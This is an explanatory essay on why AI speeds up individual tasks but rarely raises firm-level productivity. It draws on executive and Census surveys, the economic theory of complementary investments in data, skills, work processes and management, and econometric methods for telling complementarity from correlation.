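# What firms must change for AI to raise productivity: data, skills, work processes and management

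## Why faster tasks do not always make a more productive firm

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) to make predictions from past data, recognise objects in images and, with generative AI, produce text, computer code and pictures. Generative AI spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Firms buy these tools mainly to get more out of the people and equipment they already have. In experiments, the tools often help people complete individual tasks faster, but most executives see no change in their firm's overall productivity. Economists have offered several explanations. One that matters a great deal to managers is that AI may raise a firm's productivity only if the firm also invests in usable data, trained staff, redesigned work processes and suitable management.

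### Four terms

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Economists usually measure output as value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. A design studio with ten staff and £1 million of value added a year therefore has a labour productivity of £100,000 per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) relates output to all measured inputs, including machines, buildings and software. A bakery that makes more bread with the same bakers, ovens and flour has raised its TFP.

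A standard formula connects the two. If Y is output, K capital, L labour and A total factor productivity, then

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), and therefore ln(Y/L) = ln A + α × ln(K/L).

The exponent α is the weight of capital in production, often about 0.3. With that value, 10 percent more capital per worker (capital deepening) raises labour productivity by about 3 percent and leaves TFP unchanged. Any labour productivity growth beyond that is counted as growth in A.

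Intangible capital consists of lasting productive assets without physical form, such as an insurer's cleaned and labelled archive of past claims. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most industries can use and that leads to further inventions and new ways of working in each of them. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI has the characteristics of such a technology.

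### Gains on single tasks

Hazan (2026), in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*, reviews the experiments on individual workers and puts the typical gain at 14 to 40 percent. The lower figure comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. Agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. Novices improved by 35 percent, while the most experienced agents hardly improved at all. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time people needed for professional writing tasks by 40 percent and raised the quality of their texts by 18 percent.

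The figures in this range are not directly comparable because they use different measures. A 40 percent cut in time amounts to a 67 percent rise in output per hour, so the writing result is much larger than the customer-support result. In a third experiment, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those using GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and improved the quality of their work by 40 percent. Those gains held for tasks within the model's abilities. On tasks outside them, consultants with AI reached the correct answer less often than consultants without it.

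These numbers may also not carry over to a firm. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that researchers in such studies usually pick narrow, well-defined tasks, prompt participants to use the tool and often train them. Ordinary employees decide for themselves whether to use AI and on what, and may choose badly. Imas cites a survey in which only 36 percent of workers felt properly trained to use AI.

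### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest international survey of the question. Between November 2025 and January 2026, nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia answered the same questions. Overall, 69 percent of firms used some form of AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. Text generation was the most common use, at 41 percent of firms, and only 9 percent used AI in robotics.

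The executives then estimated how AI had changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. Eighty-nine percent said it had made no difference. Yotzov and colleagues converted the answers to numbers (7.5 percent for a large effect, 2.5 percent for a small one, zero for none) and calculated an average gain of 0.29 percent over the whole three years.

That 89 percent includes firms that do not use AI at all, so it modestly overstates how often AI users saw no effect. Even if every firm that saw an effect was an AI user, that would be 11 percent of all firms out of the 69 percent that use AI, so only about one user in six saw a change it could quantify. The same executives expect much more over the next three years, with an average gain of 1.4 percent overall and 2.3 percent among American executives. These forecasts deserve some weight because executives' predictions of sales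 and employment have tracked later results well in the American and British panels. But the effect of a technology that keeps changing is harder to forecast than ordinary sales.

A second survey looks more closely at where gains appear. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned 734 American financial executives around the end of 2025 and measured productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the second from the first:

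implied productivity growth = growth in revenue due to AI − growth in employment due to AI.

In their direct answers, executives reported an average productivity gain of 1.8 percent for 2025, but the implied gain was 0.6 percent. For 2026, they expected a gain of 3.0 percent on the direct measure and 1.8 percent on the implied one. The implied gains in 2025 were largest in finance, at about 0.8 percent, and in services that employ many graduates. They were roughly 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and lower-skill services.

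An average gain of 0.6 percent in one year seems to conflict with 0.29 percent in three. The distribution of answers explains part of the difference, because a minority of firms produces the whole average. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues show that the median firm had no gain in 2025 on either measure, and that even the firm at the 75th percentile had an implied gain of zero.

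That minority tends to invest in order to improve its products or serve customers better. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms that rated new or better products as a very important motive had implied productivity growth 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than other firms in their sector. The margin was the same for firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Wanting to cut labour costs made no reliable difference. Baslandze and colleagues also split the expected gains with the formula given above and attribute only about 15 percent to capital deepening. They call the rest revenue-based TFP. They had data on revenue but not on value added, so a firm that used AI to charge higher prices would count as more productive.

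### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

Adoption is much lower in official American statistics. The Census Bureau added detailed AI questions to its regular business survey from November 2025 to early 2026, and about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses these answers to estimate that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. The share rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more.

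In the same season, a Census survey put AI use in the US at 18 percent and a survey of American executives put it at 78 percent. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks the mix of firms is the most likely main cause. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 2 percent of the Census respondents and 27 percent of those in the executive survey, which also weights its results by employment. But similar weighting raises the Census figure to only 32 percent, so much of the gap must have other causes. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may read the question as one about substantial use, that some of them do not know what their colleagues are doing, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

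The sources agree far better on how deeply firms use AI. In the Census data, 57 percent of firms with AI use it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, business strategy and IT. Production and distribution are among the functions where it is rarest. According to Baslandze and colleagues, the median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, or $357 per employee, and the median firm with 500 or more employees planned to spend $300,000, or $258 per employee. More than half of that money goes on subscriptions, services and training.

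Later survey rounds differ widely on how fast AI use is spreading. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in its region every August. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that the share of those firms using AI rose in a year from 40 to 61 percent in services and from 26 to 51 percent in manufacturing. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year.

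### Five explanations for the gap

Arithmetic may explain much of the difference between task results and firm results. The share of working time a firm saves is roughly the share of its workers who use AI, times the share of their week spent on the affected tasks, times the share of time saved on those tasks. In the New York survey, the median share of workers using AI was 17 percent among AI-using service firms and 7 percent among manufacturers. If these workers spend a tenth of their week on writing and AI cuts that time by 40 percent, the service firm saves 0.17 × 0.10 × 0.40, or about 0.7 percent of its hours, and the manufacturer saves 0.3 percent. These savings are about as large as the gains executives report, so small gains for a firm are consistent with large savings on individual tasks. Under these assumptions, they are also an upper limit, because an hour saved raises sales per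 employee only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people.

Low use may not fully explain why faster tasks do not always make a firm more productive. If it did, productivity should rise as use does. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 45 percent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in May 2026, up from 33 percent in August 2024. But Baslandze and colleagues found that although firms that invest in AI gain more than firms that do not, spending more adds only a little.

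Others think it is too early to see the gains. Electric motors reached factories in the 1880s, but Hazan, following the economic historian Paul David, dates their measurable effect on overall productivity to the 1920s, after firms had replaced multi-storey buildings full of drive shafts with single-storey plants. Many firms in the surveys started using AI recently, so a question about the past three years covers a long period before they used it. Productivity may even fall before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and American factories followed it with earlier, industrial forms of AI. But being too early could explain almost any disappointing result, so the explanation can be tested only if someone specifies what firms are doing in the meantime and how long that should take.

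A third possible explanation is mismeasurement. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and Baslandze and colleagues see a similar pattern in the gap between their 1.8 percent and 0.6 percent estimates. They think AI has already improved quality and workflows, and that revenue will follow. As evidence, they note that the gain executives reported directly for 2025 is about equal to the gain implied by their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026. This is suggestive, but both numbers come from the same people, one of them is a forecast, and executives who overrate AI would produce the same pattern. Survey scales can also hide real gains, because an executive who suspects an improvement of half a percent over three years will probably tick "no impact".

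Weak tools may be part of the explanation, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the experiments found large gains with models that are now old. Among the American firms that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025, 42 percent called the technology immature, the most common reason in the survey. In New York in August 2026, about a quarter of non-users said that AI was not yet good enough to benefit them, while about half said that their kind of work did not suit it. Even useful output needs checking, and Hazan reports a 2026 study by the software company Workday in which reviewing and correcting AI output took up 37 to 40 percent of the time that AI had saved. The executives' answers cover three years, a period that includes the early models, so the surveys are weak evidence of what current models can do.

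The last explanation is that firms have bought the tool without making complementary investments, the spending on data, skills, processes or management that raises its return. A faster first draft does little for a firm if the draft then waits as long as before for the same manager's approval. Such investment appears thin. Thirty-six percent of the American firms that had not invested in AI gave an untrained workforce as a reason. Among AI users in the New York survey, just over a third of service firms and somewhat more than a fifth of manufacturers had retrained workers because of AI, mostly to do their existing jobs better. This explanation overlaps with the one about time, because building a database or reorganising a department takes years.

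Direct evidence is harder to find. Firms in the Census supplement reported whether they had trained staff, adjusted workflows or bought new technology for AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that had made more of these investments, and had spread AI across more functions and tasks, also performed better commercially. However, firms that are already doing well can more easily afford all of this, so their success may have led to the investment. By contrast, in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, firms that invested in AI to develop their workforce had no higher productivity growth than other firms, though this result is based on what executives hoped to achieve, not on whether they paid for any training.

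## How one investment raises the return to another

Two investments are complements when having one raises the gain from adding the other. In ordinary speech "complementary" often means little more than "useful together", so economists use a precise test. Let A and B be two practices, and write 1 if a firm has a practice and 0 if it does not. If f is the firm's profit, with A listed first, then A and B are complements when

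f(1,1) − f(0,1) ≥ f(1,0) − f(0,0).

The left side is what A adds in a firm that already has B, and the right side is what A adds in a firm without B. The difference between the two sides is the interaction:

interaction = f(1,1) + f(0,0) − f(1,0) − f(0,1).

Swapping A and B leaves this number unchanged, so if redesigned work raises the return to AI, AI raises the return to redesigned work by the same amount. Textbooks often call two inputs complements only if a higher price for one reduces use of the other. The definition above, which economists trace to Francis Edgeworth, is broader, since it also covers things without a price, such as a rule about who may approve a payment.

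### A worked example

Imagine an insurer with a yearly profit of 100. It is considering an AI tool that reads claims and drafts decisions. It is also considering a redesign of the work, so that claims handlers can settle small claims without a manager's signature. The invented profits are:

| | Old way of working | Redesigned work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 97 |
| AI | 92 | 115 |

If the firm only adopts AI, the tool's drafts still wait for the same signature, and the licences cost more than the tool saves. If it only redesigns the work, claims handlers spend longer on decisions they used to pass upwards and make some expensive mistakes. If it does both, the tool picks out the doubtful claims and the handlers settle the rest the same day.

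The interaction is 115 + 100 − 92 − 97 = 26. AI lowers profit by 8 under the old way of working but raises it by 18 under the new one. The redesign lowers profit by 3 without AI but raises it by 23 with AI. The difference is 26 in both cases. A manager who tested each change separately and added the results would predict a profit of 89 from doing both, and so would probably never try the combination.

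Evidence that two investments are complements does not show that making both would raise profit. If profit with both changes were 95 instead of 115, the interaction would still be positive, at 6, but the insurer would earn the most by changing nothing.

Whether two investments count as complements can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a firm's output is 100 with neither AI nor training, 120 with AI alone, 110 with training alone and 132 with both. AI adds 20 units of output without training and 22 with it, so the interaction is 2 and the two are complements. In percentages, AI adds 20 percent either way, so the interaction is zero. Many studies measure output in logarithms, which amounts to comparing percentages and is the stricter test when both practices raise output.

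### Clusters, stalled change and cheaper tools

If AI and redesigned work are complements, firms should tend to have both or neither. Suppose AI costs some insurers more than others, perhaps because their computer systems are older. An insurer that has redesigned its work will buy AI even if it costs up to 18 more than in the example, while one that has not will buy it only if it costs at least 8 less. In a survey of such insurers, AI would be concentrated among those that had redesigned their work, but the same pattern would appear if rich firms simply bought every new thing.

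Gradual change can also stall. Either step alone lowers profit from 100, to 92 for the AI tool or 97 for the redesign, so an insurer that requires every project to pay for itself will reject both. A pilot of the AI tool under the old approval rules would show a loss of 8, and the insurer might reasonably conclude that the tool does not work. The problem is worse if the IT department decides on the tool and the claims department decides on the redesign, because neither has a reason to go first. If the insurer goes ahead in stages, it would lose 3 in the meantime by starting with the redesign, compared with 8 by starting with AI.

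A cheaper AI tool raises demand for its complements. Suppose the tool at first costs 20 more than in the table. Profit is then 72 with AI alone and 95 with both, so the insurer does best by investing in neither. When the price falls to the level in the table, the insurer does best by investing in both, so it now pays for the redesign even though the redesign's own cost has not changed. If the price falls by another 10, profit is 102 with AI alone and 125 with both. The tool is now profitable on its own, so the stall disappears. But if the insurer buys only the tool, it gains 2 instead of the 25 it would gain from doing both.

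### Why factories changed so many things at once

Economists worked out much of this theory by studying manufacturing. By the 1980s many manufacturers were moving from mass production, with long runs of a single product, to flexible production of many products in small batches. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) tried to explain why machinery, product ranges, inventories, delivery times and quality control were changing together.

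In one model of a profit-maximising firm, choices about equipment, production and products reinforce one another. Programmable machines make it cheaper to switch between products, so shorter production runs become worthwhile. With shorter runs, a factory can keep less stock and still fill orders quickly, which makes it cheaper to offer a wider range of products. A firm that changes its products more often also gains more from programmable machines and computer-aided design.

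The mathematics extends the two-practice definition to any number of practices. Let x and y be two lists of choices, each giving the level of every practice. Write x ∨ y for the list that takes the higher level of each practice, and x ∧ y for the list that takes the lower. Profit is supermodular if, for every x and y,

f(x ∨ y) + f(x ∧ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y).

Setting x = (1,0) and y = (0,1) gives the original inequality. When profit is supermodular and one practice becomes cheaper, the firm has no reason to cut back on the others and usually has a reason to expand them. Cheaper computing could therefore lead a firm to change its inventory, product range and delivery without a separate cause for each change.

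Milgrom and Roberts needed this method because ordinary calculus compares small adjustments and works best when profit has a single smooth peak. The insurer's choices are all-or-nothing, and its profit has two peaks, at 100 and 115, so a method based on small steps could end at the lower one.

In 1995 the two economists applied the theory to Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment famous for paying factory workers by the piece. Piece rates encourage speed, but they work better alongside Lincoln's other policies. Bonuses discourage careless work, and job security makes workers less afraid of losing their jobs if they produce faster. A rival that copied only the piece rates might get fast, shoddy work and a resentful workforce.

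This theory explains why a sensible firm would change many practices together, but it does not measure how strongly any two of them interact. It also assumes that every two practices either complement each other or at least do not conflict. That is a demanding assumption, because AI, data, skills, work processes and management form ten pairs. If one pair conflicts, a cheaper AI tool no longer guarantees more investment in the other four.

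### Computers, work organisation and skills

The best-known test of these ideas concerns ordinary computers. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, studied about 300 large American firms, with data mostly from 1987 to 1994. They combined figures on each firm's computers with a survey of how it organised work, including its use of self-managing teams and how much control employees had over how they did their jobs. They also measured workers' skills and education.

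Bresnahan and colleagues wanted to know whether computers were raising demand for skilled workers. They suspected that the cause was computers combined with reorganised work and new products and services. They found evidence that all three complemented one another, both in what firms chose to invest in and in how productive they were. Firms that adopted the combination tended to employ more skilled people. Computers also had a larger effect on the demand for labour in firms that had reorganised. But the researchers surveyed work organisation only once, in the mid-1990s, so they could not observe whether firms bought computers before or after reorganising.

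Evidence from other countries is more mixed. Giuri, Torrisi and Zinovyeva (2005) followed 540 Italian manufacturers from 1995 to 2000 and found no clear support for full complementarity among information technology, skills and organisational change. They did find strong evidence that technology and skills go together, and the productivity gains varied with firm size. Dostie and Jayaraman's *Organizational redesign, information technologies and workplace productivity* found large returns to computer use in Canadian workplaces. But redesign and computers could be either complements or substitutes, and the gains from redesign depended on the industry.

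Incomplete measurement may explain some of the disagreement. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of empirical studies of complementarity in organisations, recommends studying many elements of an organisation at once, because a few describe it poorly. If redesigning work raises productivity only when managers also change how they reward staff, a study of computers and redesign alone could miss the effect. But if researchers attribute every negative result to the absence of some unmeasured element, no result could count against the theory. The safer reading is that computers and reorganisation often raised each other's returns, particularly in large American firms, but not everywhere.

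### A different meaning of "complementary assets"

Management writers often use "complementary assets" in the sense David Teece gave it in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). Teece argued that inventors often lose the profits from their inventions to other firms because selling an innovation also takes manufacturing capacity, distribution and after-sales service, and whoever controls these may collect most of the money. For example, the British company EMI brought the first CT scanner to market in the early 1970s but left the business within a decade, while competitors with stronger sales and service networks, such as General Electric, prospered.

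A hospital that buys a scanner also needs trained radiographers, a sensible appointment system and doctors who know when to order a scan. These affect how many patients the hospital can diagnose, but not whether EMI or General Electric earns the profit. Similarly, a software company's sales force helps it capture the profits from an AI model, but productivity depends mainly on complements that help the model do useful work, such as a customer's clean records.

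### Helpful, essential or redundant

Some complements are strict requirements, while others only help. A tool that predicts machine breakdowns is useless without data from the machines, so a factory that buys the tool without having that data wastes its money. Staff untrained in writing instructions for a chatbot still benefit from it, so a firm can ask whether training them would add enough to cover its cost. AI can speed up tasks without the firm being reorganised, as the writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment worked much faster with ChatGPT without any such change. But reorganisation may still be necessary before faster tasks raise profits.

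A model by the economists Gries and Naudé includes both essential inputs and substitutes. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, use it to argue that adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity. For tasks that AI can do, the model has roughly this form:

output of a task = (hours × workers' skill) + (AI specialists × algorithms × data),

with weights for how productive people and AI are at the task. The second bracket is a product, so if a firm has no data or no specialists, AI contributes nothing however good the algorithms are. If the firm has some of each, doubling the data doubles what an extra specialist adds. The plus sign between the brackets means that people and AI can replace each other within the task.

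Two investments are substitutes when having one lowers the gain from the other, which reverses the inequality at the start of this section. Suppose a travel company's profit is 100 with neither a translation tool nor language lessons for its staff, 110 with only the tool, 108 with only the lessons and 112 with both. The interaction is 112 + 100 − 110 − 108 = −6. Lessons add 8 without the tool but only 2 with it, so the company has less reason to pay for lessons if it buys the tool.

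Workers' skill may be a substitute for AI in one task and a complement in another. Cho and colleagues adjust the model so that the gain from AI falls with a worker's ability on tasks that AI does reliably, and rises with ability on tasks where AI makes mistakes, because capable workers notice the errors. The customer-support study described earlier fits the first pattern, since novices gained far more than experienced agents. The evidence for the second is thinner. On a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, the Boston consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than those without it. This shows the danger of relying on AI for such tasks, but not that more skilled consultants avoided it. If the adjustment is right, the value of training will change as models improve, because skill in catching errors matters less once errors are rare.

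### Complements outside the firm

A firm cannot build every complement to AI itself. Early attempts to use AI in drug discovery struggled partly because biomedical data were scattered or inaccessible, which no single drug company could fix. In *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) tested whether conditions beyond a single firm's control affect what it gains from AI. They studied more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022, so their results mostly concern machine learning, image recognition and robotics before generative AI became widespread.

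Zeng and colleagues define "domain AI readiness" as the degree to which a technical field has already combined its knowledge with AI, and they measure it with patents. Patent offices assign each invention to one or more technical classes. For each year, they counted how often each non-AI class appeared on the same patents as an AI class, ranked the classes and scored them from 0.1 to 1, with 0 for classes that never appeared alongside AI. A firm's readiness is the average score of its patents. For example, a firm with one patent in a class scoring 0.8, six at 0.5 and three at 0.6 has a readiness of 0.56.

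A separate index measures each firm's own AI capability by combining mentions of AI in annual reports, the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, and the value of AI-related assets. These assets include computers, servers, software and websites, and the terms counted in annual reports include "mobile payment", so a firm could score well for its general use of digital technology.

Firms in readier fields had more AI capability, as the theory of complements predicts. AI capability also went with better results the following year when readiness was higher. In the main estimate, one extra point on the capability index changes revenue per employee by approximately

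−3.0 percent + 2.7 percent × readiness.

At zero readiness, an extra point goes with a fall of 3 percent. The fall is about 1.7 percent at the average readiness of 0.48 and about 0.3 percent at the maximum of 1. Zeng and colleagues describe the overall effect in highly ready fields as positive, but these figures put it at roughly zero. For total factor productivity, an extra point goes with a fall of about 1.4 percent even at full readiness. An alternative estimate, based on the number of AI policies in each firm's province, gives much larger numbers with the same pattern. The study is therefore evidence that readiness and AI capability are complements, but it does not show that investing in AI made firms more productive, even the best-placed ones. For new products, which the study measures by trademark applications, the estimated effect of AI capability is positive and grows with readiness.

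Readiness can rise because a firm moves into new fields or because its existing fields absorb more AI. Zeng and colleagues separated the two and found a clear interaction only when existing fields absorbed more AI. Fields can change quickly. The patent class for machine-tool parts climbed from the second-lowest tenth of the ranking to the top tenth between 2016 and 2022. Universities and research institutes seem to contribute, since a rise in their AI patents in a class tended to precede a rise in companies' AI patents in the same class. Patents by individuals showed no such pattern.

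Zeng and colleagues therefore advise firms in unready fields to wait, and not to change fields for the sake of AI. The losses they estimate at low readiness give some support to waiting. The case against changing fields is weaker. The estimated interaction for firms' own moves was 2.0 percent, not far below the 2.7 percent in the main estimate, but it was so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or much larger.

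## How to tell complementarity from correlation

Economists test for complementarity by checking which investments firms make together (a co-adoption test) or how well firms perform with different combinations (a performance test). But either test can come out positive without any complementarity. Well-run firms may buy AI, train their staff and earn good profits even if neither investment makes the other more valuable.

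### The co-adoption test

A co-adoption test checks whether firms that have one practice are more likely to have the other, other things equal. It requires a survey of each firm's practices and basic facts such as its size and industry, but no data on performance. For AI and training, the usual equation is

AI = a + b × training + c × controls + error,

where AI and training are 1 for firms that have them and 0 for the rest. If 30 percent of firms that train their staff use AI, compared with 10 percent of similar firms that do not, b is 0.2. Complementarity predicts a positive b. Brynjolfsson and Milgrom (2012), in *Complementarity in Organizations*, call this the correlation test.

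Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, ran regressions of this kind on official surveys from 15 countries. The surveys date from 2017 to 2023, so they mostly cover AI use before the generative AI boom. AI use was associated with skills in information and communication technology (ICT) in five of the six countries with data, and with ICT training in two of five. It was associated with other digital technologies and infrastructure in all nine countries with data on them. These results are consistent with the idea that AI needs a digital foundation, but give weaker support for the role of training.

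A positive b can have many other causes. A parent company may order its subsidiaries to adopt both AI and training, or a consultancy may sell the two as a package. The test also depends on managers' judgement. If most managers wrongly believe that AI and training belong together, b will be positive even though the combination brings no extra gain.

Researchers who rely on correlation can also miss complementarity where it exists. A young software firm may gain a lot from AI but little from training, because its staff already have the skills. An old manufacturer whose machines record no data may gain little from AI but a lot from training. In a sample of such firms, AI and training would rarely occur together, even if each raised the return to the other.

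### The performance test

A performance test asks whether having both practices yields more than the sum of their separate effects. It requires data on practices and on output or profit, and usually on inputs such as staff and machinery. The equation is

output = a + b × AI + c × training + d × (AI × training) + controls + error.

Here b is what AI adds without training, c is what training adds without AI, and d is the interaction. Without controls, d can be calculated from the average outputs of the four groups. A positive d means AI is associated with a larger gain in firms that train.

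The invented firms below show how correlation can be mistaken for complementarity. AI adds 2 to output and training adds 3, and the true interaction between them is zero. Some firms are also of high quality, perhaps because of a gifted management team, and this quality adds 10 whatever else they do. The researcher cannot observe quality.

| Group | Output of an ordinary firm | Output of a high-quality firm | Share of high-quality firms | Group average |
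|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 110 | 20% | 102 |
| AI only | 102 | 112 | 20% | 104 |
| Training only | 103 | 113 | 20% | 105 |
| Both | 105 | 115 | 80% | 113 |

AI adds 2 with or without training, but the researcher sees only the last column and calculates an interaction of 113 + 102 − 104 − 105 = 6. AI therefore seems to add 2 without training and 8 with it. The extra 6 comes from the better firms in the last group.

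Hidden quality does not always produce a false interaction. Suppose the shares of high-quality firms were 20, 50, 50 and 80 percent in the groups with neither practice, AI only, training only and both. The averages would be 102, 107, 108 and 113. AI would seem to add 5 instead of 2, but the interaction would correctly come out at zero. With shares of 20, 80, 80 and 80 percent, the interaction would come out at −6, and AI and training would look like substitutes. This bias would cancel out a true interaction of 6. Knowing that better firms adopt more is therefore not enough to judge a performance test. The interaction is biased when the share of better firms in the group with both practices differs from what the other three groups would predict.

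A firm may also pay for a change years before it benefits. Dostie and Jayaraman acknowledge that their mixed Canadian results may reflect only short-run effects.

### Benefits that managers know about and researchers do not

A harder problem arises when the hidden factor is how much a firm would benefit from AI, rather than a quality that helps the firm equally whatever it buys. Managers who expect a large benefit from AI are more likely to buy it, which economists call selection on gains. A guest post on the World Bank's blog traces the idea to Gary Becker and Barry Chiswick, who argued in 1966 that people's choice to stay in education is related to what they gain from it.

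The insurer in the previous section has profits of 100 with neither change, 92 with AI alone, 97 with redesigned work alone and 115 with both, so the interaction is 26. Suppose there are many such insurers, and a regulator picks half of them at random and makes them redesign their work. AI also brings each insurer an extra profit or loss that its managers can foresee but a researcher cannot. These amounts are spread evenly between −20 and +20.

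Under the old way of working, AI lowers profit by 8, so an insurer buys it only if its extra is at least 8. Thirty percent do, and their average extra is 14. After a redesign, AI raises profit by 18, so any insurer with an extra above −18 buys it. Ninety-five percent do, and their average extra is 1. The researcher observes average profits of 100 with neither, 106 with AI alone, 97 with the redesign alone and 116 with both. The measured interaction is 116 + 100 − 106 − 97 = 13, half the true figure. The few insurers that bought AI without redesigning were unusually well suited to it, so AI alone looks more profitable than it would be for the average insurer.

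More generally, for AI and training,

measured interaction = true interaction + (H₂ − H₁) + (G₂ − G₁),

where H₂ is the average hidden benefit of AI in firms with both practices and H₁ is the average in firms with AI alone. G₂ and G₁ are the same quantities for training. Strong complementarity tends to make both brackets negative, because a firm that already has one practice will add the other even if its hidden benefit is small. The brackets can turn positive if the firms that benefit most from AI also benefit most from training, perhaps because a capable IT department helps with both.

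In *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, Athey and Stern (1998) analysed this problem in a general model of a firm that chooses several practices at once. They found that the direction of the error depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the hidden returns to each are correlated. They propose estimating the productivity equation together with equations for the adoption of each practice. This works only if the researcher has data on outside factors that shift adoption and are unrelated to the hidden returns.

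The two tests also work best under different conditions. In the insurance example, a co-adoption test gives the right answer because 95 percent of redesigned insurers use AI, compared with 30 percent of the others. If the insurers had instead adopted AI at random, the co-adoption test would find nothing and the performance test would give exactly 26. This is a good reason to run both, but Athey and Stern also showed that several common methods can err in the same direction, so agreement between methods is weaker confirmation than it seems.

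### Ways to rule out other causes

Control variables are the simplest remedy. They let the researcher compare firms that are alike in size, industry, age and anything else measured that might affect both adoption and performance. In the table above, comparing ordinary firms with each other, and high-quality firms with each other, gives the correct interaction of zero. Controls can change a result greatly. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American factories with more AI in 2021 had higher value added before controls, but slightly lower productivity after controlling for size, industry, management, machinery and other differences. Controls cannot correct for anything the researcher has not measured, and a poor measure of quality removes only part of the problem.

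With data from several years, a researcher can use fixed effects, which give each firm its own constant in the equation. This compares each firm with itself over time, so any advantage that stays the same from year to year, such as a good location, drops out. Fixed effects don't remove advantages that change. For example, a new chief executive may buy AI, start a training programme and win new customers in the same year. Fixed effects also make careless survey answers more damaging, because a mistaken answer in one year looks like a real change. McElheran and colleagues point out that this tends to push estimates towards zero.

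Difference-in-differences compares the change among AI adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period, which removes the effects of a boom or recession that affects both equally. To test whether AI and training are complements, a researcher makes this comparison separately for firms that had already trained their staff and firms that had not. Suppose every firm starts with an output of 100. Among firms with training, adopters reach 108 and non-adopters 103, a difference of 5. Among firms without training, adopters reach 104 and non-adopters 102, a difference of 2. The estimated interaction between AI and training is 5 minus 2, or 3. This estimate is credible only if adopters would otherwise have grown at the same rate as non-adopters, or if any gap in growth would have been the same with and without training. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the firms' growth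 in the years before adoption.

An instrument is a factor that shifts AI adoption and affects performance only through adoption. A lottery for AI vouchers would be a good instrument. If 40 percent of winners and 20 percent of losers use AI, and winners' average output is higher by 1, the estimated effect of AI is 1 ÷ (0.40 − 0.20) = 5. This estimate comes entirely from marginal adopters, the firms that use AI only because they won a voucher, so it may be wrong for firms that would have bought AI anyway. It is also wrong if winners spent part of the voucher on new computers. Lotteries are rare, so researchers usually have to argue that their instrument is valid, as McElheran and colleagues do for plant managers' reports on whether a lack of AI expertise held back adoption.

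A placebo technology is one whose use should not depend on the supposed complement. If good management predicts AI use because AI needs it, good management should predict the use of some other technologies less well or not at all. If good managers buy more of everything, it should predict the use of them all. To distinguish these explanations, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, compared AI with robots and other technologies in British firms. The comparison is less informative if the technologies are at different stages of adoption. When almost every firm already has the placebo technology, researchers have few non-users to compare with users.

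A randomised experiment assigns AI to firms by chance. With enough firms, those with and without AI are alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. But McElheran and colleagues doubt that giving AI to random firms would yield a realistic average effect, since much of the gain depends on adjustments that each firm has to work out for itself. A short trial could find no gain even if AI would have raised productivity after three years of changes.

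### Why chance must decide both investments

Random variation in AI use alone can identify the effect of AI, but not the effect of a complement that firms chose themselves. Suppose AI raises productivity by 6 units in firms with good managers and by 2 in other firms, and that good managers train their staff while other managers don't. A perfect experiment with AI would correctly find a gain of 6 in firms with training and 2 in firms without it, but training might have nothing to do with the difference. If so, a firm without good managers that copied the training would still gain only 2 from AI.

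The same applies to even a good instrument for AI, which does not explain why some firms train their workers and others do not. This limits the conclusions we can draw from a European study of AI, training and data spending, and from any other study that sorts firms by a complement the firms themselves chose.

The clean design randomly assigns AI and training separately, creating four groups of firms: neither, AI only, training only and both. A researcher can then calculate the interaction directly from the four group averages. Some firms in the AI-only group may pay for training themselves, so the researcher should compare the groups as first assigned, which measures the effect of being offered both.

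Such experiments need many firms. If σ² is the variance of output across firms and n firms are split equally into four groups, the variance of the estimated average effect of AI is 4σ²/n, because it compares two halves of the sample. The variance of the estimated interaction is 16σ²/n, because it combines four quarters. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect therefore takes four times as many firms. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, detecting it equally reliably takes 16 times as many, so an experiment large enough to detect the average effect of AI may be far too small to detect a complementarity.

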